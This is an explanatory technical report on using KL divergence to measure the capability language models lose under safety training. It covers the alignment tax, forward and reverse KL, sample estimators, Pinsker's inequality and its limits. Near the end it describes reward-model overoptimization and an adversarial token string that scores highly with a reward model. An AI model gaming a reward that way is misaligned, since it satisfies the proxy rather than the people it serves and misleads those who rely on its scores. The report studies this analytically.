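# KL divergence as a measure of what language models lose when undesired output is trained away

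## The trade-off and the terms used to describe it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the text so far, it assigns every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. To generate text, software draws a token from the distribution, appends it and repeats the step. This procedure produces all of the model's output, including translations from French, bug fixes and insults, so for most purposes a model is a probability distribution over texts.

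Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, adjusts a model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) to make a very large collection of documents as probable as possible. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) write the training objective, the formula that training maximises, as the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the documents. The formula doesn't distinguish good documents from bad ones, so the resulting models reproduce falsehoods, abuse and people's private details along with everything else. They also don't reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows how Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, followed by text about the governor of Florida, a gambling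 law and the calendar for 2009.

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further, usually on far less data, to change how it behaves. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate a fixed set of example outputs. In most reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a scoring function grades them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This is called on-policy training because the model being trained generates the training text. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, so it may already have been fine-tuned.

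### Why suppressing one output disturbs others

Suppose a developer trains a language model to stop producing insults. Probabilities add up to one, so making insults less likely makes other continuations more likely, which could be harmless. But the model uses the same parameters to produce insults, polite replies and Python functions. A training step that lowers the probability of an insult therefore also changes the probabilities of the other two, by amounts the developer did not choose. If the model then does worse at tasks it could do before and was not being trained on, researchers call this forgetting.

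Unwanted text is also hard to separate from wanted text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which efforts to reduce toxicity made models worse at modelling text from under-represented groups, because of prejudicial correlations in the training data. If a group's name is common in abusive text, training against the abuse also lowers the probability of harmless sentences that contain the name. Korbak and colleagues argue that filtering all undesirable content out of the pretraining data instead severely handicaps a model's capabilities.

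### The alignment tax

The capability a model loses when it is trained to behave better is called the alignment tax. The usual citation is Askell, Bai and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits them with the first study of it. The phrase is older, and Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces it to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who attributed the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". In a comment under Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah explained it as "extra technical cost for safety".

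Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, added a measurement on language models. They compared test scores with and without a 4,600-word prompt they had written, which contained 14 fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On coding problems, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, noticeably better. They headed the passage "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". A prompt does not change a model's parameters, though, and they warned that more intensive interventions could still reduce performance. Ouyang and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on human feedback to make InstructGPT, then applied the term "alignment tax" to losses from training, which they saw on several public benchmarks.

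People use the term "alignment tax" for more than lost performance. markovial, in *Alignment Tax*, also counts developer time and extra computation. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates the performance tax from the development tax (staff, computation, payment for human feedback) and from the time it takes to get an aligned model to market. KL divergence bears only on performance, so the term refers to the performance tax from here on. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this tax as the model's score on a general test suite before safety training minus its score afterwards. A model that drops from 70 to 67 has a tax of 3 points.

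The result can be negative. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reports that, in mathematics, process supervision, which rewards a model for each sound step of its reasoning, outperformed rewarding only correct final answers. The paper also describes process supervision as safer because it encourages reasoning that humans endorse. Leike prefers to express the tax in computation. If a tuned model regains its old performance only by generating two answers and keeping the better one, it needs twice the computation, a tax of 100%.

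Developers watch the tax because it may determine whether a safety method gets used. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," Ouyang and colleagues write. Leike argues that customers who need the lost capability move to a competitor whose model is equally capable and less aligned, and that in a competitive market even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. He gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He concedes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways, so his argument relies more on plausible economics than on data. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they have no customers to lose.

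Researchers now present a low tax as a selling point. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made models better behaved by adding stories of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining*, their paper, lists a "minimal safety tax" among its four main findings, with an average loss of at most 4 percentage points across seven benchmarks.

### A single number for capability

Seven benchmarks test a small sample of what a language model can do, and no complete list of its abilities exists. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models and found that about 57% were for open-ended generation and brainstorming. Only about 18% were for classification and question answering, which automatic benchmarks mostly test. A model could therefore keep its score on every public test and still get worse at most of what people ask of it.

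Benchmarks also have practical faults. Askell and colleagues found that on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, changes in formatting affected the score much more than their prompt did. Small models fail many tests outright, so those tests can't show whether a model has lost ability. Korbak and colleagues, whose models had 124 million parameters, had to pick tasks that a model of that size could do at all. Benchmarks are also hard to use during training, which relies on a gradient, a calculation of how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the objective. A count of correct answers often doesn't provide a usable gradient. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* replaces the benchmark score with a surrogate because of this difficulty and the resources needed to run tests.

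Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an attractive surrogate because it requires only some text and the probabilities that two models assign to it, with no answer key or list of tasks. Computing it takes little enough compute to compare many training runs, and Korbak and colleagues used it, alongside a score for behaviour, to choose their training settings. It also has a gradient, so developers can add it to the training objective as a KL penalty, a term that lowers the objective as the model diverges from a reference model.

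The reference model is the fixed point of the measurement. It may be the base model or a different, stronger one, a choice that changes what the number means. For two distributions P and Q over the same texts x, the definition is:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL divergence is the average, over texts drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each text's probability under P to its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

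Take a base model that answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". Averaging over the tuned model's answers gives

KL(tuned‖base) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37 nats.

Averaging over the base model's answers gives

KL(base‖tuned) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.51 nats.

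Forward KL averages over text from the reference model, and reverse KL averages over text from the tuned model. Here the base model is the reference, so forward KL is KL(base‖tuned) and reverse KL is KL(tuned‖base). A reverse KL of 0.37 nats means that a typical answer from the tuned model is about 1.4 times as probable under the tuned model as under the base model. Divergence adds up across independent questions, so a hundred questions of this kind would give a reverse KL of 37 nats. A figure for whole passages therefore means little without their length.

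The gap between 0.37 and 0.51 widens quickly as training pushes the probability of "no" towards zero. At a probability of 0.01, the reverse KL is 0.64 nats and the forward KL is 1.61. At exactly zero, the reverse KL is only 0.69, while the forward KL is infinite. This happens because the forward KL weights each answer by its probability under the base model, which is one half for "no", while the reverse KL uses the tuned model's probabilities and so gives little weight to answers that have become rare. Someone who trains away a common behaviour can therefore report a modest or a very large divergence for the same model, depending on the direction.

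### Misalignment scores and the Pareto frontier

The trade-off is between capability and the amount of undesired content in a model's samples, which researchers measure with an automatic misalignment score, where lower is better. Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples from each model and averaged their scores. For toxicity, the score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a sample was toxic. For personal data, it was the number of items such as names and email addresses per character, and for code, it was the number of Python style guide violations per character.

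Alignment gain is the amount by which training lowers the misalignment score or raises the reward. Korbak and colleagues use the misalignment score with its sign reversed as their reward, so the two measures are equivalent. In other work, the reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer.

A good misalignment score means little on its own, because a model that writes almost nothing will rarely write anything offensive. Ouyang and colleagues had people rate their models' continuations of provocative prompts. The model with only supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic, but it was also the least preferred and the worst at continuing the prompt, and the researchers suspected that its responses were very short or degenerate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models go wrong, recommends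 measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

With two measures, a model can be better than another on one and worse on the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. Here are four invented models, all fine-tuned from a base model with a misalignment score of 0.020:

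| Model | Misalignment score | Alignment gain | KL from the base model (nats) | On the frontier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.015 | 0.005 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 0.008 | 0.012 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 0.009 | 0.011 | 6 | No |
| D | 0.002 | 0.018 | 10 | Yes |

Model B dominates model C because it has a lower misalignment score and has moved less from the base model, so there is no reason to pick C on these two measures. A, B and D are all on the frontier, so choosing among them requires a judgement about how much capability to give up for cleaner output. The frontier depends on which models are compared. A fifth model with a misalignment score of 0.002 at 3 nats would dominate both B and D and remove them from the frontier.

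The discussion so far treats a nat of divergence as a unit of lost capability. Korbak and colleagues said only that the link was likely, and they noted that training against undesired content can shift a model's distribution without affecting its performance on other tasks. B and C achieve nearly the same gain, but C has moved twice as far from the base model. In real comparisons, a gap like that could come from the training objective. The divergence needed for a given improvement may also depend on which behaviour the developer is trying to remove.

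## Which model the divergence is measured from, and how it is estimated

Researchers use KL divergence both to gauge a trained model's ability, by comparing it with a stronger model, and to measure how much training has changed it, by comparing it with the model it started from. The same training run can lower the first divergence and raise the second.

### Distance from a stronger model

Korbak and colleagues measured how far their small models were from GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. For models trained on Python, they used a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's code model, instead. They drew 4,096 samples of at most 64 tokens from the stronger model and computed, for each small model π,

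KL(GPT-3‖π) ≈ average over the samples of [ ln p_GPT3(x) − ln π(x) ]

This is a forward KL, because the text comes from the reference model. To reduce noise, they scored every model on the same samples.

With the samples fixed, the average of ln p_GPT3(x) is the same for every model, so only the second term can affect a comparison. Suppose GPT-3 gives its own samples an average log-probability of −180 nats, while model A gives them −230 and model B gives them −236. The divergences are then 50 and 56 nats. If the GPT-3 figure were wrong by 20 nats, both divergences would shift by 20 and the gap would still be 6. Ranking models by this divergence is therefore the same as ranking them by their log-likelihood on text GPT-3 wrote, which is an ordinary language-modelling test.

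This makes the divergence a plausible gauge of ability, since predicting GPT-3's text takes grammar, facts and some sense of where a paragraph is going. But Korbak and colleagues caution that the measure favours models trained as GPT-3 was, with no constraint on content. GPT-3 sometimes writes insults, and a model that has learned not to write them gives those samples a lower probability and so gets a worse score. In earlier experiments, replacing GPT-3 with InstructGPT gave very similar results. This is somewhat reassuring, but InstructGPT is derived from GPT-3, so it is not a very independent check.

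A small model has a large KL divergence from GPT-3 whatever its training objective, so the absolute figure is of little use for measuring what safety training loses. The useful quantity is the difference between the model's divergence and that of an ordinarily pretrained model of the same size, which can be positive or negative.

### Drift from the starting point

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual reference is the model as it was when that stage of training began. Lambert describes the procedure in a 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. The developer generates text from the model in training, looks up the log-probability of each generated token under both models, and subtracts. This is a reverse KL because the text comes from the model in training.

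Drift is zero before the first update, and any change in the output distribution, good or bad, makes it positive. Lambert notes that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. He also shows a healthy run of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, in which drift rises and then fluctuates over about a million training episodes while the reward increases.

The two measurements differ on the yes/no question from the previous section. Suppose the right answer is "yes", a stronger model gives it probability 0.9, and the base model gives it 0.5.

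| Model | Probability of "yes" | Forward KL from the stronger model (nats) | Reverse KL from the base model (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Tuned towards the right answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Tuned towards the wrong answer | 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.37 |

Drift is the same for the model that learned the answer and the model that unlearned it. We can treat drift as a loss only if we assume that changes nobody asked for are mostly harmful.

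Some training methods also move the reference. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses an exponential moving average of the model's own parameters as the reference. After each update, the reference becomes a weighted mix of its old parameters and the model's current ones, so it lags behind the model. The divergence then reflects only recent change. A model trained this way could end up far from where it started even though the KL stayed small throughout.

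### What each direction charges for

The previous section showed, with an answer whose probability fell towards zero, that forward KL is large when the tuned model no longer produces text that the reference model did. Reverse KL is large when the tuned model often produces text that was unlikely under the reference. Suppose a base model gives a stock refusal with probability 0.001, and safety training raises this to 0.5 while scaling down all other replies equally. The reverse KL is 2.76 nats and the forward KL is only 0.69. Reverse KL is higher because it averages over the tuned model's replies, half of which are now the refusal, which is 500 times as probable as before. Forward KL averages over the base model's replies, almost all of which have only halved in probability.

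Lambert uses the standard terms for the two directions as training objectives. Forward KL is "mass-covering" because the tuned model must keep some probability wherever the reference has it. Reverse KL is "mode-seeking" because it penalises the tuned model only on outputs that model produces, so the model can concentrate on a few favoured outputs.

Forward KL can therefore stay low even when a model produces bad new text. Suppose a model matches GPT-3 except that, at every token, it puts 10% of its probability on gibberish that GPT-3 never writes. GPT-3's tokens keep 90% of their probability, so the forward KL is −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats per token and 6.7 nats over 64 tokens. Nearly every 64-token passage from this model would contain gibberish, and the reverse KL would be infinite. In practice, Korbak and colleagues found their forward measure sensitive to the worst failures they saw, such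 as repetition and loss of variety, but they describe this only as a qualitative impression.

Papers don't name the two directions consistently, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. For example, Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use "reverse" for KL(reference‖tuned), which is forward KL in this report.

### Tokens, passages and prompts

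Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because the sum in the definition runs over every possible text. The chain rule of probability makes the problem manageable, because it turns the log-ratio for a passage into a sum over tokens. For reverse KL, Tang and Munos write the result as

KL(tuned‖reference) = average over the tuned model's texts of Σₜ KL( tuned next-token distribution at t ‖ reference next-token distribution at t )

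Each term compares two distributions over a finite vocabulary, so a computer can calculate it exactly. Only the average over preceding text has to be estimated by sampling.

Dividing by length keeps longer answers from inflating the sum, but the per-token figure can be calculated in two ways. If one answer has 10 tokens, another has 100, and each has a log-ratio of 5 nats, the result can legitimately be reported as 5 nats per answer, as 0.09 nats per token if all the tokens are pooled (10/110), or as 0.28 nats per token if the two answers' own per-token rates are averaged.

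The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that researchers evaluating prompted models report an average over a collection of prompts. Suppose safety training shifts a model's answers to dangerous requests by 20 nats each and its answers about cooking by 0.1. The average is 2.1 nats if 10% of the prompts are dangerous requests and the rest are about cooking, but about 10 nats if half are dangerous. Korbak and colleagues avoided this choice by sampling from GPT-3 without a prompt, so their figure describes general text rather than, for example, answers to questions.

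### Three estimators

Anyone estimating reverse KL from samples starts with a ratio, r, for each sampled text. This is its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the tuned model. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that most later work cites, compared three ways of turning r into an estimate:

k1 = −ln r

k2 = ½ (ln r)²

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

The expected value of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, but individual values are often negative, so an average over a few samples can be negative too. k2 is never negative, but its expected value differs slightly from the KL divergence. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Over the tuned model's samples, r averages exactly 1, so adding r − 1 doesn't change the expected value. It also makes every value at least zero, because ln r is never larger than r − 1.

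For the tuned model that answers "yes" with probability 0.9, against a base model at 0.5, the three work out as follows.

| Estimator | Value when the sample is "yes" | Value when the sample is "no" | Average (true KL 0.37) | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of bell curves with different centres. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. When the true KL was 0.5, the bias of k2 was 25%, and the standard deviation of k3 was 1.7 times the true value, compared with 2 times for k1. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2. In the yes/no example, however, k3 is no steadier than k1.

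On whole passages, k3 can be much worse than k1. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model, already trained on film reviews, to write positive ones, then drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 short prompts. The true divergence was about 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The ratio for a passage is a product of many token ratios, so it is occasionally enormous. In this experiment, the enormous ratios came from negative reviews, which were quite likely under the original model but which the tuned model rarely wrote. k3 is unbiased in theory, but its average depends on these rare values, and Amini and colleagues attribute the shortfall to numerical instability. The problem was worst for neutral and negative prompts. Training code usually applies k3 to each token and adds up the results,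 which keeps the individual ratios smaller.

Amini and colleagues recommend sampling the text but computing the divergence at each token exactly, over the whole vocabulary. Their estimate is unbiased and never negative, and it had a standard deviation of 0.11 in the same test. The method needs both models' full next-token distributions, which take a lot of memory during training. As a compromise, Zhang and Ba compute the terms for the k most probable tokens exactly and estimate the rest from a sample.

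The k3 estimator is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the distribution it treats as the source, according to PyTorch's manual page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. On other text, such as a fixed set of human-written answers, its result is still non-negative but does not estimate KL in either direction.

### When the estimate becomes part of training

An estimator with the right average can still move training in the wrong direction, because training uses its gradient. Changing the tuned model's parameters changes both the log-ratio of each text and how often the model writes that text. Differentiating an estimate on fixed samples accounts only for the change in the log-ratio.

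Tang and Munos worked out how this affects each estimator's gradient. The gradient of k1 averages zero. In the yes/no example, if the probability of "yes" rises slightly from 0.9, ln P("yes") rises at a rate of 1/0.9 and ln P("no") falls at a rate of 1/0.1. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, these give 0.9/0.9 − 0.1/0.1 = 0, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model. The average of k2 is wrong, but its gradient is correct for a single choice. The gradient of k3 is that of the KL measured in the opposite direction.

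Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the consequences in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They put the k1 or k3 estimate either in the reward, where it is subtracted from each sample's score and not differentiated, or in the loss, where the software differentiates it directly.

| Estimator | Where it enters | Correct gradient for whole-passage reverse KL, on average? | Training |
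| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | No | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | No | Stable |

GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses k3 in the loss. This was stable but produced weaker models than using k1 in the reward. At one penalty strength, k1 in the reward raised Qwen's average score by 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on, and by 6% on mathematics. Llama gained more on mathematics (about 16%) than on the sciences (about 4%). Both models did better with k1 in the reward, but two models are too few to show which subjects benefit more.

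Shah and colleagues did not test k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared all three estimators, and only k2 trained stably. It used diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps, so the result may not carry over to models that write from left to right.

Researchers also disagree about whether the whole-passage gradient is the right target. It penalises each token for the divergence of every token after it. Zhang and Ba report that this does not help in long reasoning and tool-using tasks, and they recommend penalising each token separately in the loss. The main experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators* capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which may explain some of the difference.

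The choice of estimator also affects the trade-off between reward and divergence. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with their exact per-token method and 18 with the plain sampling method, over a range of penalty strengths. The exact method produced 76% of the models on the combined Pareto frontier. A measured difference between two training objectives could therefore come partly from how their KL penalties were computed.

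### An artefact of control tokens

A KL figure can also rise because the format of the test text is unfamiliar to the model. Conditional training, one of the objectives Korbak and colleagues compared, inserts a control token before each sentence or line of the training data to mark it as good or bad. The user then prompts the model with the "good" token to get clean output. The test text comes from GPT-3 and contains no such tokens.

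Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences untagged during training and found that this slightly improved the measured KL, with a negligible loss of alignment. They suspect that untagged text had been unfamiliar input for the model, and that a little exposure helped. If so, part of the original divergence came from the format of the test. When scoring these models, they also put the "good" token in front of every GPT-3 sample and between the lines of every Codex sample.

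The tags themselves may also add to the measured divergence. A model trained with tags on 99% of sentences should assign a probability of about 0.99 to a tag at the start of a sentence. If GPT-3's next sentence starts with an ordinary word, the tags add about ln 100, or 4.6 nats, at that point, unless the evaluation code excludes them and rescales the other probabilities. The increase could be far larger if every training sentence had a tag. This would not affect users, because the software can block the tags when generating text.

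### What to report with a KL figure

A reader can interpret a KL figure only if the report states:

- the reference model, and whether it stays fixed during training
- the direction, written as a formula
- the prompts, the number of samples, their maximum length and the sampling settings
- whether the figure is per token or per passage, how the average treats length, and the unit
- the estimator and, if it is part of training, whether it enters the reward or the loss
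- anything added to the text before scoring, such as a control token
- the figure for an untreated comparison model, measured in the same way.

In their toxicity experiments, Korbak and colleagues estimated KL(GPT-3‖model) per sample of up to 64 tokens by averaging the plain log-ratio over 4,096 unprompted samples from GPT-3's unmodified distribution. For conditionally trained models, they put a "good" token in front of each sample. For the misalignment scores, they sampled from their own models at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and cut off the least likely tail. The KL estimates and misalignment scores therefore describe the same model under different sampling settings. Toxic text that the model gives a small probability can affect its KL but seldom appears in the samples used to score misalignment.

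## What a small or large divergence says about capability

The argument for using KL divergence as a proxy for lost capability starts from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much a model's average score on a test can change for a given KL divergence between its old and new output distributions. A small divergence therefore rules out a large drop in that score, though a large divergence can occur without one.

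### From divergence to test scores

KL is linked to test scores through another measure of distance, total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two models give to each text. In the earlier yes/no example, both probabilities move by 0.4, so total variation is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. Total variation is also the largest possible change in the average of any score between 0 and 1. Scoring "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 gives this largest change, raising the average from 0.5 to 0.9.

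Pinsker's inequality limits total variation in terms of KL:

change in average score ≤ total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

In the example, the reverse KL is 0.37 nats, which limits the change in probability to at most 0.43, close to the true change of 0.4. The forward KL is 0.51 nats, which gives a looser limit of 0.51. Both limits are valid, so someone who has measured both directions can use the smaller one.

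| KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible change in a score between 0 and 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 or more | 1, so no limit at all |

The limit on how much a score can change is proportional to the square root of the divergence, so a developer who wants to halve the limit must cut the divergence to a quarter. Unlike a benchmark result, the limit applies to every such score at once, including accuracy on tests that nobody has written yet.

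The limit grows in proportion to the range of the score. Suppose a base model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a command that deletes a customer's database, and fine-tuning raises this to one in a thousand. The reverse KL is only 0.006 nats. If a deletion costs $1 million, the expected cost per answer rises from $1 to $1,000, well within the $54,000 increase that the inequality allows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some unbounded scores have no limit. If the scores under the reference model are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. This problem doesn't affect accuracy, which is always between 0 and 1.

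### Long answers use up the guarantee

The inequality uses the KL of the whole answer, which is the sum of the divergences of its individual tokens. At 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token answer reaches 0.5 nats, and the average score could change by up to 0.5. At 2,000 tokens the total is 2 nats, and the inequality no longer limits the change. To limit the change to 0.1 on 500-token answers, the average divergence would have to stay below 0.00004 nats per token.

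*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a related guarantee weakens as answers get longer. The guarantee limits the error in an approximation that reinforcement learning uses to predict how much an update will raise the reward. For a 4,096-token answer with at most 0.0001 nats of divergence at any token, the classical version limits the error to 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. The paper's tighter versions lower the limit to 8.2 if the whole answer's KL is 0.01 nats, and to 4.1 with separate measurements of total variation. Both limits are still too large to rule anything out. Pinsker's inequality gives a more useful limit on a simpler quantity, how much the score can change. With 0.0001 nats at every token, the answer's KL is 0.41 nats, which limits the change to 0.45.

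Modern models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the theorem rarely gives a useful number for a whole response. It applies best to short answers and very light fine-tuning.

### Forgetting, and the prompts that the guarantee covers

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a version for forgetting in language models. They consider a model that has learned one task and then trains on another, and they ask how much its average reward on the old task can change:

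|old-task reward before − old-task reward after| ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

Here B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL per token. With B = 1, H = 500 and D = 0.001, the limit is again 0.5. The result depends on these assumptions:

- The reward is a single number for the finished answer, and its range is finite.
- The prompts come from the old task.
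- The text before each token comes from the model as it was before the new training.
- The divergence is forward KL, with that earlier model as the reference.

The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to each prompt separately, then averages over prompts, using the fact that an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. It then uses the chain rule to replace the KL of a whole answer with H times the average KL per token.

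The assumption about prompts matters most in practice. KL penalties in reinforcement learning usually cover only the prompts of the training task, so a model can stay close to the original model on those prompts while changing a lot on others. Luo and colleagues argue that such a penalty can prevent forgetting only if the new prompts are similar enough to the old ones, and in their experiments it didn't reliably prevent forgetting.

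A small KL limits the loss of capability only on the kind of prompts where the KL was measured. *DSO* (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reduced gender bias in models that answer questions about images by adjusting the models' internal activations instead of retraining them. It proves that a small reverse KL preserves capability, because a score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most √(KL/2). But it measured KL on the task where bias was being removed, such as picking out the doctor in a picture, and tested general ability on MMMU, a broad set of questions with images. The measured KL therefore doesn't limit how far the MMMU score can fall. At full strength, the method lowered the MMMU score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 46.0% to 37.7%, while Gemma 3 12B went from 46.7% to 47.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

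Even when the prompts are the right ones, an average can hide a severe loss on rare ones. Li and colleagues prove that a limit on the KL of a whole answer, which averages over the contexts that arise, does not imply a limit on the KL in the worst context, however small the first limit is. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is in Welsh. The base model gets 99% of these right, and after fine-tuning the model always gives one of the wrong answers that used to make up the other 1%. The reverse KL on Welsh prompts is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but the average over all prompts is only 0.0046. The inequality correctly limits the change in average score to 0.05 (the true change is 0.001), even though the model now gets every Welsh prompt wrong.

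### Large divergence without lost ability

Above 2 nats, the inequality puts no limit on how much the score can change, and the score may not change at all. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to open every answer with "Certainly", which it previously did 1% of the time, and changes nothing else that affects correctness. The reverse KL is then at least 4.6 nats per answer, even though accuracy hasn't fallen.

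Kwa and colleagues give a more extreme case. They searched for a token string that a reward model would score highly and found one with a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. A model that copies Llama 99% of the time and writes this string the other 1% has a reverse KL of 13.35 nats, but its average reward is only about 0.026 higher than Llama's. Its average on any score between 0 and 1 can differ from Llama's by at most 0.01, because 99% of its output is the same. The forward KL is small too, at most −ln 0.99 or about 0.01 nats, and this alone is enough to limit the change in the average score to about 0.07.

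Improvements also increase KL divergence, as the yes/no table in the previous section showed, so distinguishing them from losses requires a test with correct answers.

Removing unwanted text also adds to the divergence, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a base model writes insults in 1% of its outputs, and training makes each of those outputs e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely while scaling up the probability of all others equally. The reverse KL is 0.01 nats and the forward KL is 0.09. Making the insults even rarer would raise the forward KL without further affecting useful output. A developer who treats all of the forward KL as damage is therefore counting part of the intended result as damage.

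### Why KL from GPT-3 needs a different argument

Korbak and colleagues measured capability by the forward KL from GPT-3. The support for this measure is that predicting GPT-3's text takes ability, along with any agreement between the measure and other tests. Pinsker's inequality doesn't support it, because the bound is uninformative once the total KL reaches 2 nats. For 64-token samples, that is about 0.03 nats per token, and a model with 124 million parameters is much further than that from one with 175 billion.

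They caution that the measure favours models trained like GPT-3, which follows because removing insults that GPT-3 would produce itself increases the divergence. They also note that the measure reacts to repetition and loss of variety, and they measured those failures separately, using the entropy of the words across 2,048 samples and the proportion of distinct tokens within each sample. None of their training objectives caused significant repetition or collapse in absolute terms, so outright collapse probably doesn't explain the KL differences between their finished models. The measure is most trustworthy in cases that a reader of the samples would also spot.

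KL and a benchmark clearly disagree for the code models. Filtering, which discards the worst-scoring training documents, gave the largest KL penalty of any objective on Python code. It was also the only objective to match ordinary pretraining on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, when each model had 100 attempts per problem. This is one result on one small model size, but we would expect this sort of mismatch if part of the KL reflects a change of style.

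### How well KL predicts changed answers

Research on compression offers a cleaner check, because compressing a model, for example by storing its parameters less precisely, changes its outputs without any aim of improving them. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that KL correlates well with flips, the percentage of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 5% of answers flip each way, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of answers have changed. The correlation supports KL as a measure of how many answers change, which isn't the same as how many get worse.

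A larger study, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), suggests that total variation is better than KL even for predicting flips, which are changes in the most probable next token. The study covers 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The flip rate closely followed total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Predicting it from KL required taking the square root and applying a factor that varied fourfold across models and types of text. The study also compared pairs of compression methods, reported on different models and texts, whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The method with more flips had the lower KL in 11% of cases and the lower total variation in 1%.

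A reported KL is an average over tokens, so a bound on total variation computed from its square root ignores how the divergence is distributed. Suppose one model diverges by 0.01 nats at every token, and another diverges by 1 nat at only 1% of tokens. Both have an average KL of 0.01. Pinsker's inequality allows a total variation of 0.07 at every token of the first model. For the second, it allows 0.71 at the affected tokens, which averages to 0.007 over all tokens. The same KL can therefore allow ten times as many tokens to change in the first model as in the second.

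### Small, targeted changes

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note that some changes to a model raise KL without affecting the reward, while extremely small, well-targeted changes could alter its behaviour substantially. They advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised a model, since reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL than picking the best of several samples did.

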